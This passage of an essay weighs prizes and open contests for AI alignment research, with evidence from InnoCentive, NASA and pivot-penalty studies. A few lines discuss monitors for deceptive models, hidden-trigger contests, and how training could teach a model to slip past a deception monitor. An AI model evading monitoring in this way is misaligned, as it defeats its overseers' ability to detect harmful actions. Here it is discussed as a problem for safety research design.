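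Jones's theory is about established knowledge that newcomers have to master, so it doesn't transfer easily to a field as young as alignment. According to tsvibt, reading everything on the subject wouldn't be enough, because the answers don't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare alignment to alchemy, a field in its infancy.

The burden of knowledge may still apply to the subjects alignment draws on. Someone using statistical physics to study neural networks first has to learn statistical physics. This is a reason to prefer experienced researchers from other disciplines to beginners, and it fits Wentworth's preference for physicists. Tom Reed describes a similar bet by Resolution, an organisation that plans to have mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists work on alignment theory with extensive help from AI. AI models can already propose conjectures, look for counterexamples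 and check proofs, so alignment specialists could focus on supplying the questions.

### Recognising good work

The most serious premise for anyone running a contest is that judges can't identify good entries. MIRI's version of Yudkowsky's essay says that the field has no way to recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* quotes Yudkowsky putting this more briefly: "The problem is that the verifier is broken." He and Soares still argued in 2025 that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. Wentworth took a similar position at the end of that year. He expects to need AI's help if time is short, but thinks progress would then depend on whether people understand enough to distinguish it from "slop".

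Christiano considers Yudkowsky's claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is a reasonable starting point, but the pattern may not hold for proposals about systems that nobody can yet build or test. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes experimental work from conceptual work. Much alignment research is experimental, and people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate other science. People test conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which is a much weaker check.

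If, as this argument assumes, almost nobody can recognise good alignment work, it is also hard to show that long immersion produces it. Christiano argues that Yudkowsky has no record of predictions or technical achievements that would justify deferring to him, and that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established fields routinely solve. MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that lets people shut it down is therefore little evidence that the task is impossible. One commenter on *The Plan*, who had separately spent some time studying language and human concepts, didn't think Wentworth's main theoretical idea was much progress, but admitted to not having followed the work in detail.

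A panel of alignment specialists could easily reject an outsider's proposal for reasons that other specialists would dispute. Yudkowsky answers that a few people can judge well even if the field as a whole can't. But he names only himself, and says he lacks the stamina to evaluate everything funders might support. By his account, then, a contest could handle only as many conceptual entries as he could evaluate himself.

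## The case that the form of the problem decides

A contest doesn't need judges with rare expertise if a computer can check the entries. People who hold the third view would therefore open alignment problems of this kind to everyone and leave the rest to researchers on grants and salaries, whatever they think of outsiders in general.

### Problems with and without structure

Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six features of a well-structured problem. Simon was an economist and a pioneer of AI, and wanted to know which problems a machine could work on. The first feature is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, along with a mechanical way to apply it. The other five are that the solver can:

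- describe the starting point, the goal and every state in between;
- tell which moves are possible from each state;
- express everything they learn about the problem in the same terms;
- predict the effects of their actions exactly, if the problem involves the outside world;
- do all this with a practical amount of computation.

Proving a theorem in formal logic has the first feature, because a program can check each step. Designing a house has almost none of these features, because the client supplies a budget and some needs, and nobody can list in advance every shape and material the architect might consider.

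Simon didn't think there was a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even a theorem can become easier when the solver brings in ideas from outside the original formulation. An architect makes designing a house more structured by dividing it into smaller tasks, and some of these are fairly well-structured, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Simon concluded that nearly all problems start out ill-structured, and that people make some of them well-structured while preparing to solve them.

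Jackson Nickerson and Todd Zenger applied this distinction to companies in 2004. They claimed that the more easily a company can divide a problem into parts, the better the problem suits a market, where outsiders sell solutions (summarised in Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009, *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*). Dividing it requires knowing how the parts interact, and gives each part a clear criterion for a solution. If the parts interact in unknown ways, managers do better to keep the problem inside the company. The parts can still be very hard to solve. Britain's longitude prize of 1714 specified how accurately a method had to locate a ship, but nobody knew which method would work.

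Many alignment problems are hard to divide in this way. One team might build a monitor that detects deception in a model's written reasoning, while another finds a better way to train the model. If the new training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, it may teach the model to get past the monitor. The combination could then fail even though each team met its own criterion.

### Paying before or after the work

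Economists call money paid before the work, such as a grant, "push" funding, and money paid for results, such as a prize or bounty, "pull" funding. Another kind of pull funding is the advance market commitment, in which sponsors promise to subsidise purchases of a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a specification and buyers want it. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a pneumococcal vaccine on these terms.

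Oscar Delaney writes in *AI safety prizes* (2026) that pull funding works well when the funder can't predict who will succeed, a valid solution is easy to verify, and publicity helps.

The first condition matters because a funder who knows the best person for a job can hire them. AI safety funders may know that person more often than advocates of prizes assume. *Industrializing a small field* gives the example of Aumann and Lindell, who developed a framework that has been borrowed for research on verifying what AI developers do. The essay reports finding no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered them money to do more. A prize would be an indirect way to reach people whose names are already in the literature.

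A mathematical proof is easy to verify, but in policy research it can be harder to judge an idea than to have one. Publicity lets a prize attract more effort than the money alone would, though it is a disadvantage on sensitive subjects. Austin replied to the forum version of Delaney's essay that organisers overrate the importance of the prize's size. Austin thought it mattered more to seek out possible entrants, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback.

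Delaney also argues that AI philanthropists could give more, perhaps over twice as much, by investing their money now and paying for results later. Another reader pointed out that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth no more to an entrant than £1 million today.

These conditions rest mostly on economic theory and case studies. Challenge Works itself acknowledges that few studies have convincingly shown what would have happened without the prize.

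### What pull funding costs

Entrants optimise for whatever the rules reward. If the criterion is slightly wrong, the winner may satisfy it without doing what the funder wanted. A panel of experts can refuse to reward such an entry, but Delaney warns that entrants will then try to guess what the panel likes, and that judging will take more of the experts' time.

Rivals also repeat each other's work and hide their results. In a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, competing teams can together spend more than the solution is worth. Heidi Williams points out in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of research on prizes, that some duplication is useful when nobody knows which approach will succeed. Secrecy is harder to defend in alignment, where newcomers already struggle to find out what others have tried. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, provided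 the entrants publish them.

Many people also can't afford to enter. If 200 equally good entrants compete for a single $1 million prize, the average payout is $5,000, but 199 entrants get nothing. Peter Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, observes that people shouldn't be indifferent to that risk with their own money, and that many don't have the savings to work unpaid. Williams adds that academics may only be able to pursue a prize if it fits research that someone else is already paying for. Open contests are supposed to help independent researchers, but those with no savings and no employer are therefore badly placed to enter. Wildeford recommends a main prize large enough to be worth competing for, plus start-up money, milestone prizes and many small awards for other good attempts.

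Wildeford also warns that organisers often think they have explained what they want when they haven't. Entrants then waste their time, or do good work and find that the judges wanted something else. *Pulling on AI safety with money* (2026) describes a contest in which the XPRIZE foundation introduced new rules partway through, and many teams left. Several of the remaining teams met the objective criteria but failed a subjective assessment, and XPRIZE awarded no grand prize. Challenge Works notes, however, that rigid rules leave no room for unexpected discoveries, so organisers can't solve these problems just by refusing to change the rules.

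The entrants' time doesn't appear in the funder's budget. In a comment on Wildeford's notes, Erich Grunewald estimated the time spent on a contest that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, ran to find new causes to support. He guessed that each of the 143 entries took 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge. That comes to about 3,900 hours of writing and 200 of judging, or two years of full-time work. These were offhand guesses, and some entrants might not have done anything useful with the time otherwise. But if the guesses are even roughly right, counting only the judges' hours leaves out most of the time spent on the contest.

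### Which alignment problems fit

Delaney is most optimistic about prizes for verifying how people use computing hardware. One proposal is to modify data centres so that they can run AI models but not train them. A funder could specify the cost and performance of a working device, or promise to buy a certain number. Such a device would be useful for AI safety, but building it isn't an alignment problem in the usual sense, because it would constrain the people who own the computers rather than make an AI system do what its developers intend.

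AI control, which tries to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned, comes next. A contest could offer a prize for a monitor that uses a weak model and a fixed computing budget to catch a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability. Delaney thinks prizes would also suit parts of interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He mentions a $50,000 contest to find a trigger that the trading firm Jane Street had hidden in a model. But interpretability changes quickly, and a prize for one method could be irrelevant a year later.

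Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment itself, or even part of one, in enough detail for a technical prize. A funder could offer billions of dollars for "solving alignment" and pay only if a diverse panel of safety researchers were almost certain that someone had done so. Delaney doesn't favour this, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Annual prizes for the best papers would reward those steps, but they might not be the best use of the judges' time.

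Delaney's ranking partly merges two questions that a funder can ask separately: whether anyone can state the problem exactly, and whether judges can easily check an answer. The table gives an example for each combination of answers.

| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to state exactly | Finding a trigger that researchers have hidden in a model. The researchers know the answer. | Making image recognition immune to small, misleading changes. Testers can't try every change. |
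| Not yet possible to state exactly | Finding new kinds of misbehaviour in an existing model. Nobody can list them beforehand, but others can rerun a demonstration. | Eliciting latent knowledge. It is unclear what counts as a model "knowing" something, and the truth may be beyond the judges. |

The image problem shows that checking can take a lot of work even when the goal is exact. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, and an attacker may leave each one alone or make it slightly lighter or darker. There are then 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A million failed attacks wouldn't prove the system immune, because a single untested version could still fool it. A mathematical proof could cover every version at once, though such proofs are difficult for large networks. Without one, organisers could at least pay other entrants to attack each submission, which would leave the judges with less to do.

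Bounties work better than a single large prize for finding new kinds of misbehaviour, because the funder doesn't have to describe the fault in advance and the finder can demonstrate it. Checking a submission is only partly easy, though, because someone still has to decide how serious the fault is.

Eliciting latent knowledge satisfies neither condition, so an organiser has to rely on judgement. Waiting can improve that judgement. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed that ten juries judge each year's work, one in each of the following ten years, and that each jury award $10 million to whoever did most to make things go well in the year being judged. Covering ten years of work would take 100 awards and cost $1 billion. Later juries would know more about which ideas had proved useful, but they would still have to agree on what "going well" means.

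Precisely stated problems with solutions that are easy to check suit contests, but they may also need human outsiders least. A commenter on *Pulling on AI safety with money* suggested that AI systems might already be able to work through alignment problems with reliable metrics, such as getting a weak model to supervise a strong one. The essay's author replied that prizes should target problems with an explicit goal and no known method, which are the problems AI is worst at. That reply becomes less convincing as AI gets better at mathematics, where many open problems have an explicit goal and no known method.

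### What a checkable version leaves out

Making a hard problem checkable may remove whatever made it important. Entrants in the hidden-trigger contest know there is a trigger to find. Someone examining an ordinary model doesn't, so if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is safe or their method is too weak. A contest for monitors has a similar weakness if it tests them on a model that researchers trained to misbehave, since a model that became deceptive on its own might act differently.

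Prizes for ordinary products have had the same trouble. In 1992, a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and Williams reports that many people blamed the high price, which the specifications had not covered.

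Adding requirements can create the opposite problem, a prize that nobody wins. In 1994, the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that clinics in poor countries could use. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents and give immediate results that a health worker with a primary education could interpret after two hours' training. Nobody claimed the prize. Thomas Kalil, who has written on prize policy, blamed the number of requirements, though the prize may also have been too small.

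Dividing a problem also risks producing solutions that don't fit together, which Simon illustrated with the British navy's design of battleships. Specialists in guns, engines, armour and other subjects each had a fairly well-structured task, but their requirements turned out late in the process to conflict, and the fourteen or so departments involved had to negotiate compromises. The winners of separate alignment contests would have no such negotiations unless somebody arranged them. *Pulling on AI safety with money* accepts that teams attracted by large prizes would concentrate on the specified target and might leave once they were paid.

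This objection applies to some problems more than others. A German prize for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could use an exact criterion that left nothing out, because the proof was itself the goal. A theorem about an AI system, however, relies on assumptions about the system and its surroundings. A computer can check that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but it can't check whether the assumptions are true.

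A simplified problem may still be worth solving despite this objection. Simon agreed that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into giving it structure. But he and Allen Newell pointed out that if this were the only hard part, someone given several problems of the same kind would find only the first one difficult. An outsider who solves a well-chosen part of an alignment problem may therefore save specialists a lot of work, even if the specialists still have to fit the parts together.

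The refrigerator contest suggests a partial safeguard, which is to pay part of the prize when an entry meets the specification and the rest if it later proves useful. For an alignment method, the second payment could depend on whether it works on models the entrants have never seen, or whether other researchers adopt it. This is weaker than a market test because customers could see the refrigerator's price before buying it, whereas researchers might use a method for years before discovering that it fails on more capable systems.

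Organisers could also spend more on choosing the problem. *Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes spending a few million dollars on this before committing billions to prizes, starting with an open contest for suggestions. Experts would then estimate what each proposed outcome was worth, and lawyers and economists would work out how to pay for it. Organisers could test a draft contest by trying to win it with a method that would be useless on the original problem, since if they succeed, entrants probably will too.

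## Do solvers from distant fields win more often? The broadcast search studies

The best-known evidence for opening problems to outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a platform where companies post research problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani found that solvers there were more likely to win when a problem lay further from their own field, a distance they called technical marginality. The statistical support is weak, though, and the solvers were mostly experienced scientists working on short, well-specified problems. How far the finding applies to alignment depends on why those solvers won.

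### Problems that company laboratories could not solve

InnoCentive began in 2001 as an offshoot of the drug company Eli Lilly. A client firm's scientists worked with InnoCentive's staff to write a two- or three-page statement of the problem, the criteria for a solution, the deadline and the prize. The median prize was $25,000. In most cases the firm's own researchers had already tried and failed, sometimes for years. Anyone could register as a solver. Solvers worked separately and couldn't see how many rivals they had. InnoCentive's staff removed submissions that didn't meet the requirements and sent the rest to the firm, which judged them without knowing who had written them.

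The study covers 166 problems from 26 firms. By the end, InnoCentive had about 80,000 registered solvers, of whom 14,659 had opened at least one full problem statement and 993 had submitted an answer. The firms declared 49 of the problems (29.5%) solved and paid for 75 submissions from 59 people.

Some of the winners came from distant fields. One firm had noticed a pathology during a research programme and couldn't tell what it meant for toxicity, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the company. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved the problem using methods common in her own field. Another firm wanted a food-grade polymer delivery system and got four winning designs, each using a different mechanism. The four winners were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs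 through the skin.

### How the study measured distance

Cases like these show that distant solvers sometimes win, but not whether they win more often than people closer to the problem. To find out, Jeppesen and Lakhani sent a survey to everyone who had submitted an answer, and 320 people completed it. Each respondent rated one problem they had attempted on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant inside their field of expertise, 4 at its boundary and 7 outside it. The average was 2.9, so the typical respondent was working inside their field, though towards its edge.

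A simple comparison of winners and losers could mislead, because people choose which contests to enter. Women, for example, might submit only when they are confident of winning. Jeppesen and Lakhani therefore used a model with two stages. The first stage covers 12,786 people who opened a problem, and estimates how likely each was to submit an answer. It takes into account:

- the size of the prize, and whether the firm wanted physical evidence that the solution worked;
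- whether the problem matched the person's stated interests, and how many problems they had opened before;
- the person's gender and ethnicity, which software inferred from their name.

The second stage estimates a respondent's chance of winning from their distance, gender, scientific interests, experience of similar problems and hours worked. Linking the two stages is meant to account for anything unrecorded that makes people both more likely to submit and less likely to win.

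This correction has a weakness in its first stage, which counts only the 320 survey respondents (2.5% of the people in that stage) as having submitted. It appears to treat the other 673 people who submitted answers as if they had stayed out, so the model partly describes who fills in surveys.

The more serious weakness is that the first stage leaves out distance, because nobody asked the people who stayed out how far the problem was from their field. Suppose chemists enter chemistry contests on a whim, while physicists enter them only when they already have a good idea. Physicists would then win more often even if being a physicist were no help. Jeppesen and Lakhani accept that their result holds only for people who chose to take part, and that those who felt very far from a problem may never have tried it. *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing* similarly argues that distance can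 put people off entering.

An organiser may not care why distant entrants do well, because an open contest relies on people choosing problems they think they can solve. But the result doesn't justify recruiting experts from distant fields and assigning them a problem.

### How large the effect is

According to the study's text, each step up the distance scale raises the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by 3.3%. Of the 320 respondents, 39 won and 281 lost, so their odds were 39/281, or 0.139. A 3.3% increase would raise the odds to 0.143 and the chance of winning from 12.2% to 12.5%, a difference that would hardly matter.

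The results table points to something larger. The study uses a probit model, which has the form

P(win) = Φ(*x*)

Here *x* is a weighted sum of the solver's characteristics, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Distance has a weight of 0.087. When every characteristic is at its average in the study's tables, *x* is about 0.21 and the probability is about 58%. One more step of distance raises *x* to 0.29 and the probability by about 3.3 percentage points, to between 61% and 62%. The published figure must therefore be a rise in percentage points, not in odds. The same calculation roughly reproduces the published 23.4% advantage for women, which is also in percentage points.

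However, only 12% of the respondents won. The 58% figure is the model's estimate for an average solver before adjusting for who chose to submit. Taken literally, it means that such a person would win more than half the time if they entered, which is hard to believe for problems that company laboratories had failed to solve. Starting from 58% also inflates the apparent effect of distance, because a given change in *x* moves the probability most when the probability is near 50%. The same weight gives a smaller increase for a solver with a 12.2% chance.

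| Reading of the result | Chance of winning before | Chance after one more step of distance |
|---|---|---|
| The odds rise by 3.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| The probability rises by 3.3 percentage points | 12.2% | 15.5% |
| The model's weight, applied at the respondents' actual success rate | 12.2% | About 14% |

The last row is approximate because it leaves out the correction for who submitted, but it is probably the best guide to how distance related to winning among actual entrants. Also without that correction, an otherwise average solver would have about a 9% chance of winning well inside their field, 14% at its boundary and 21% far outside it. The 21% figure is the least reliable, since the average distance was 2.9 and few respondents can have been that far out.

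An advantage of that size would be useful to an organiser, if it is real.

### Reasons to doubt it

The estimated weight is 1.93 times its standard error, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. About a tenth of the respondents had worked in teams, and the survey had no question about how far the other members were from the problem. When Jeppesen and Lakhani removed these respondents, the estimate fell only slightly, but the *p*-value rose from 0.05 to 0.11. They attributed this to the smaller sample, which is reasonable, but a result that depends on those 36 respondents is not secure. The plain correlation between distance and winning was 0.088, too small to be significant in a sample of this size.

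The respondents were also unrepresentative of everyone who submitted answers. Nearly two-thirds of winners completed the survey, compared with 30% of the others. Of all 993 people who submitted answers, 5.9% won, about half the rate among respondents. The respondents' problems were easier too: firms declared about 40% of them solved, compared with 16% of the rest.

Solvers themselves rated how far each problem was from their expertise. Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that people with doctorates who had spent a week on a problem could judge this. That is plausible, but the respondents already knew whether they had won. Winners might remember a problem as further from their field than it was, or closer, and either would distort the result.

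The firms may also have favoured unfamiliar answers. They had already tried the obvious approaches, so a conventional entry would often have repeated something they knew didn't work. For *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* (2016), Acar and van den Ende interviewed seven InnoCentive employees about how firms chose winners. One said that an entrant needed "not just … a solution but the most novel solution". If firms valued novelty for its own sake, distant solvers had an advantage that wouldn't carry over to a contest judged only on correctness. The firms also chose which problems to post, and may have withheld those they thought outsiders couldn't solve.

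Jeppesen and Lakhani's other main result was that women were more likely to win. They treated gender as a measure of "social marginality", meaning distance from a profession's establishment, because earlier research had found that women were often excluded from the inner circles of science. Seven of the 32 women in the survey won, or 22%, compared with 11% of the men. With so few winners, one or two different decisions would have changed the result considerably. The gap is much smaller among everyone who submitted an answer, with nine of 113 women winning (8.0%) and 50 of 880 men (5.7%). Even if the difference is real, it may have nothing to do with a fresh perspective. Women who opened a problem were less likely than men to submit an answer, so those who did may have been unusually strong.

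### Who the outsiders were

InnoCentive's distant solvers came from outside the problem's field, but few were beginners. Of the survey respondents, 65% had doctorates and another 19% had other advanced degrees. On average, they had finished their education 16 years earlier. People who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better, which is weak evidence that a specialist from another field had a better chance than a generalist.

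Jeppesen and Lakhani report that 72.5% of winners based their entry partly or wholly on an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. Losing entrants did this about as often, so adapting earlier work didn't set the winners apart. But it does suggest that broadcast search was good at finding people who already had most of an answer. To solve the toxicology problem, the crystallographer only needed to read a short description and recognise that her usual methods applied.

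Applying a familiar method to one unfamiliar problem differs from moving into a new field. Researchers who change fields tend to suffer a pivot penalty, but a solver can return to their own subject afterwards.

Winners also reported spending more time on their entries, about 112 hours compared with 33 for everyone else. Some of that difference may exist because people with a promising idea have more reason to continue. Still, 112 hours is nearly three weeks of full-time work, on top of years of training, which suggests that winning outsiders don't just glance at a problem and see what the experts missed.

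The problems drew roughly 1,640 submissions, about ten each on average, and about one in 22 won. If the survey's figures hold for all the submissions, entrants spent around 61,000 hours in total, or more than 1,200 for each solved problem. The firms had much less work, because they only had to compare ten or so entries per problem with their own criteria, and InnoCentive's staff had already removed the entries that didn't qualify.

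Alignment offers fewer opportunities to reuse methods from other fields. A physicist can do this only if a suitable method exists and someone has described the problem well enough for the physicist to recognise it. Neither condition holds where researchers are still working out what the question is. The InnoCentive result therefore gives more support to Wentworth's hope that physicists will find familiar structure in alignment than to a general appeal to the public.

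There is much less evidence about beginners. *The boundary of crowdsourcing in the domain of creativity* describes online experiments comparing professionals with a crowd of mostly novices. The crowd was more creative on generalist tasks, but few hard alignment problems are likely to be generalist.

### A second look at the same platform

Acar and van den Ende studied later InnoCentive contests, from 2009 to 2012, and asked about distance in the same way. Their main sample was 230 people who had entered contests with a declared winner. Distance on its own made no detectable difference. The estimated odds ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29), where 1 means no effect.

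The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the earlier one, the increase from 12.2% to 14% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.18. The later figure also appears to be per step of the scale, and if so, 1.18 is well inside its interval. The second study doesn't confirm the advantage of distance, but it doesn't rule out an advantage of the size found in the first. In both studies, people who spent more hours on their entries were more likely to win.

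Acar and van den Ende thought the value of distance might depend on how people searched. They asked respondents how many hours they had worked and whether they had drawn on one area of knowledge or many. For people who put in little time, neither distance nor breadth mattered much. Among those who worked long hours, insiders did best when they searched widely. Outsiders did best when they concentrated on a few areas, and those who did had the highest odds of winning of any group.

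Their explanation is that insiders know the standard solutions so well that they have trouble thinking of others, and reading in other fields helps them do so. Outsiders already have an unusual starting point but don't understand the problem well, and they can't learn it while also exploring five other subjects.

If this is right, contest organisers could give outsiders a short, demanding introduction to one problem instead of a long reading list about the whole field, and could encourage specialists to look outside their field for ideas. It would also partly reconcile the arguments for outsiders and for immersion, since the successful outsiders were those who immersed themselves in a single problem, if only for weeks.

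However, the finding is fragile because it depends on how three self-reported measures interact among 218 people, only some of whom won. Acar and van den Ende point out that the data are correlational, and that it would take an experiment to show whether changing how people search changes their results.

### Original ideas and useful ones

Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, avoided self-selection by giving each person both near and distant problems. They recruited 71 carpenters, 71 roofers and 71 inline skaters. Each group has safety equipment that people leave off because it is uncomfortable: breathing masks for carpenters, safety belts for roofers and knee pads for skaters. By phone, each person suggested improvements to all three kinds of equipment, with up to five minutes for each. Experts in each activity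 then rated the 639 ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had suggested them.

People's ideas for another group's equipment were more novel than their ideas for their own, by 0.19 of a standard deviation after adjustment for other factors, but less useful, by 0.22. Differences in talent between groups couldn't explain this, because everyone was an insider on one problem and an outsider on the other two. Both effects were stronger between skaters and the two building trades than between carpenters and roofers, who have more in common.

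The averages understate what outsiders could offer a contest, because organisers care mainly about the best entries. Franke and colleagues found that outsiders had almost no advantage in novelty among the less original ideas (0.03 at the 25th percentile) but a larger one among the more original ideas (0.41 at the 85th percentile and 0.34 at the 95th). Outsiders therefore seem able to supply highly original ideas to a field that lacks them.

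But the loss of usefulness is as important as the gain in novelty. Franke and colleagues attribute it to details of a problem that are hard to communicate, such as practical constraints and side effects. A roofer, unlike a skater, knows which changes to a safety belt would get in the way on a roof. In alignment, the equivalent is knowing why a promising proposal would fail, which specialists say takes newcomers years to learn. An outsider's entry might therefore be original but wrong, as this experiment would predict.

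Five minutes of ideas about knee pads is a long way from scientific research, and more time might have helped outsiders produce something useful. The researchers had also deliberately chosen three activities that shared a problem, so the outsiders weren't random strangers. Franke and colleagues mention a similar choice by the manufacturer 3M, which was looking for ways to prevent infections after surgery. It got valuable help from a specialist in theatrical make-up, who also had to attach materials to skin without causing infection.

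Broadcast search relies on the make-up artist to notice the similarity, so it works only if the announcement reaches them and describes the problem in terms they recognise.

### What happens to unfamiliar ideas

An outsider's entry also has to get past the judges. Piezunka and Dahlander, in *Distant search, narrow attention* (2015), studied organisations that ask the public for suggestions, usually hoping to learn something they don't already know. When many suggestions arrive, reviewers have less attention for each. ESMT Berlin's *Companies failing to tap full potential of crowdsourcing* explains that organisations then simplify their filtering and concentrate on familiar ideas. In a commentary on the research, Henrich Greve concludes that under these conditions a distant idea "has to be truly exceptional to be used".

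So an organisation that attracts more entries is more likely to ignore the ones it was hoping for. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Piezunka warns that an open invitation can leave you "up to your neck in mostly-unusable ideas".

This seems to contradict the InnoCentive study, where distant solvers did at least as well as others, most likely because the judging differed. InnoCentive's firms had fixed their criteria in advance and received about ten entries per problem, already screened by people employed to do it. Organisations that collect general suggestions may have thousands to read and no clear test of a good one, so they use familiarity as a convenient substitute. An alignment contest with 200 conceptual proposals and a small panel more closely resembles the suggestion scheme. The TopCoder programming contests avoided this problem because software judged the entries.

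The bias can also grow over time. Park, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024) argue that contributors look at which ideas an organisation has chosen before, infer what it wants and adjust their submissions. Those whose ideas don't fit tend to stop submitting. ESMT Berlin's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* (2024) reports that the research covered 1.44 million ideas and that organisations ended up with a narrow range without intending to.

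The same could happen in a series of alignment contests that keeps the same judges. The first round might attract a wide range of people, but if the prizes go to proposals that resemble the judges' own work, the logicians and economists may not return for the second. Organisers could reduce this risk by awarding some prizes to good entries that use unfamiliar methods and explaining why. They could also cap the number of entries each judge reads, but they would then need more judges.

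### NASA's contests

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the InnoCentive result since 2020. The closest recent test is by Vrolijk and Szajnfarber (2023), in *The Opportunists in Innovation Contests*. They studied seven NASA contests with prizes from $50,000 to $5.5 million, on subjects such as growing human tissue and loading rock samples onto a rocket on Mars. These were much larger projects than most InnoCentive problems, and the entrants were teams from universities, companies and hobby groups.

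Vrolijk and Szajnfarber interviewed 60 of the 227 teams, including 22 of the 28 winners. They classified each team by whether it came from a different industry, whether it already had expertise close to the solution, and whether it planned to continue with the technology after the contest. They called teams with such plans "opportunists". These teams might want to start a business, establish themselves in a new industry or demonstrate something they were already developing.

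Most of the winners in these seven NASA contests were opportunists, and a team's plans for the future predicted success better than its distance from the field or its existing expertise. Distant solvers do sometimes win NASA contests. For example, a radio engineer once beat the agency's own method of predicting solar storms.

Part of this may be hindsight, because a team that is doing well has more reason to say it plans to stay. Winners also made up over a third of the interviewed teams but only an eighth of all teams, and a sample of 60 is small for comparing three explanations. The result is still consistent in one respect with both InnoCentive studies, which found that hours of work predicted success. A team that sees a contest as the start of something longer will probably put more work into it.

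For alignment, this matters most to people who want contests to bring in researchers. If the entrants most likely to win are also those who intend to stay, finding a solution and recruiting talent overlap more than they seem to. Vrolijk and Szajnfarber found that NASA reliably attracted opportunists by offering support in kind as well as prize money. An alignment funder could offer computing time, access to models, mentoring or a route to a job, all of which would be worth little to someone who only wanted the cash.

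### Dividing a problem to suit the solver

NASA's contests were unusual in asking outsiders to take on such large problems. Szajnfarber, Topcu and Lifshitz-Assaf note in *Towards a solver-aware systems architecting framework* (2022) that even supporters of open contests tend to reserve them for problems that divide neatly into parts.

Engineers usually divide a problem by its technical structure, then decide who should work on each part. Szajnfarber and colleagues used a simulation to test whether engineers should consider who the solvers are before dividing the problem. They compared several ways of dividing an abstract design problem and assigned the parts to different combinations of experts, specialists and amateur crowds. The best division depended on who was available. Some mixed arrangements gave better results at lower cost and used less of the experts' time, and they relied on divisions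 that nobody would have chosen if experts were doing all the work.

In an earlier paper, *A facilitated expert‐based approach to architecting “openable” complex systems*, Szajnfarber and Vrolijk (2018) argued that open contests could improve only some kinds of system, but that organisations could widen that range by designing their problems to be "openable" from the start.

A simulation can show that an idea is coherent, but not that it works on real problems. This one also assumes that somebody can divide the problem, which is often not yet possible in alignment. Where specialists understand a problem well enough to divide it, the simulation suggests they shouldn't just post whatever is left over from their own research plans. They could look for a piece that a statistician or a cryptographer could recognise and finish without learning the rest of the field, even if that division is inconvenient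 for the specialists.

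## How researchers fare when they enter a new field

InnoCentive's solvers could answer one question and go back to their own field. When nobody can yet state an alignment problem exactly, an outsider has to join the research, which takes longer and may go worse. Two large studies of scientists who change subject seem to conflict. One found that work has less impact the further its author has moved from their previous work, while the other found that newcomers wrote some of the most cited papers in the subfields they entered.

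### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, which *Nature* published in 2025, measured how far researchers move by looking at what they cite. For each new paper, they counted how often it cited each journal, and did the same for everything its author had published in the previous three years. If *r* is the list of counts for the new paper and *R* is the list for the earlier work, the size of the pivot is

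Φ = 1 − (*r* · *R*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*R*‖)

A paper's pivot score is 0 if it cites the same mix of journals as the author's past work, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals. Suppose a researcher has always cited two journals equally often. If their next paper takes half its references from one of these and half from a third journal, the score is 0.5. The median for 2020 papers that weren't about COVID-19 was 0.60, so a mid-range score doesn't mean that someone has changed fields.

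Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited from its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, the hit rate fell steadily from 7.4% for the smallest pivots to 2.2% for the largest. Patents, for which the researchers used technology codes instead of journals, showed the same pattern, with the hit rate falling from 8.0% to 3.8%.

Differences between researchers, such as weaker ones moving more often, seem to explain only a small part of the penalty for larger pivots. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with that person's other papers, the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits and the largest were 1.8 points less likely. That 3.9-point gap is about three-quarters of the original one.

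In the study, large pivots were even scarcer among the top 1% and the top 0.1% of papers than among the top 5%. This gives little support to an argument that supporters of open contests could make, that outsiders fail often but occasionally succeed spectacularly. Papers from large pivots tended to combine earlier knowledge in unusual ways, but they lacked the familiar combinations that usually make up most of a successful paper. This fits the safety-equipment experiment by Franke and colleagues, in which outsiders' ideas were more novel but less useful.

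The penalty appeared in 93% of the 154 scientific fields studied and has grown over five decades. Hill and colleagues attribute this to increasingly narrow specialisation, as co-author Benjamin Jones's burden-of-knowledge theory would predict.

### Is it only reputation?

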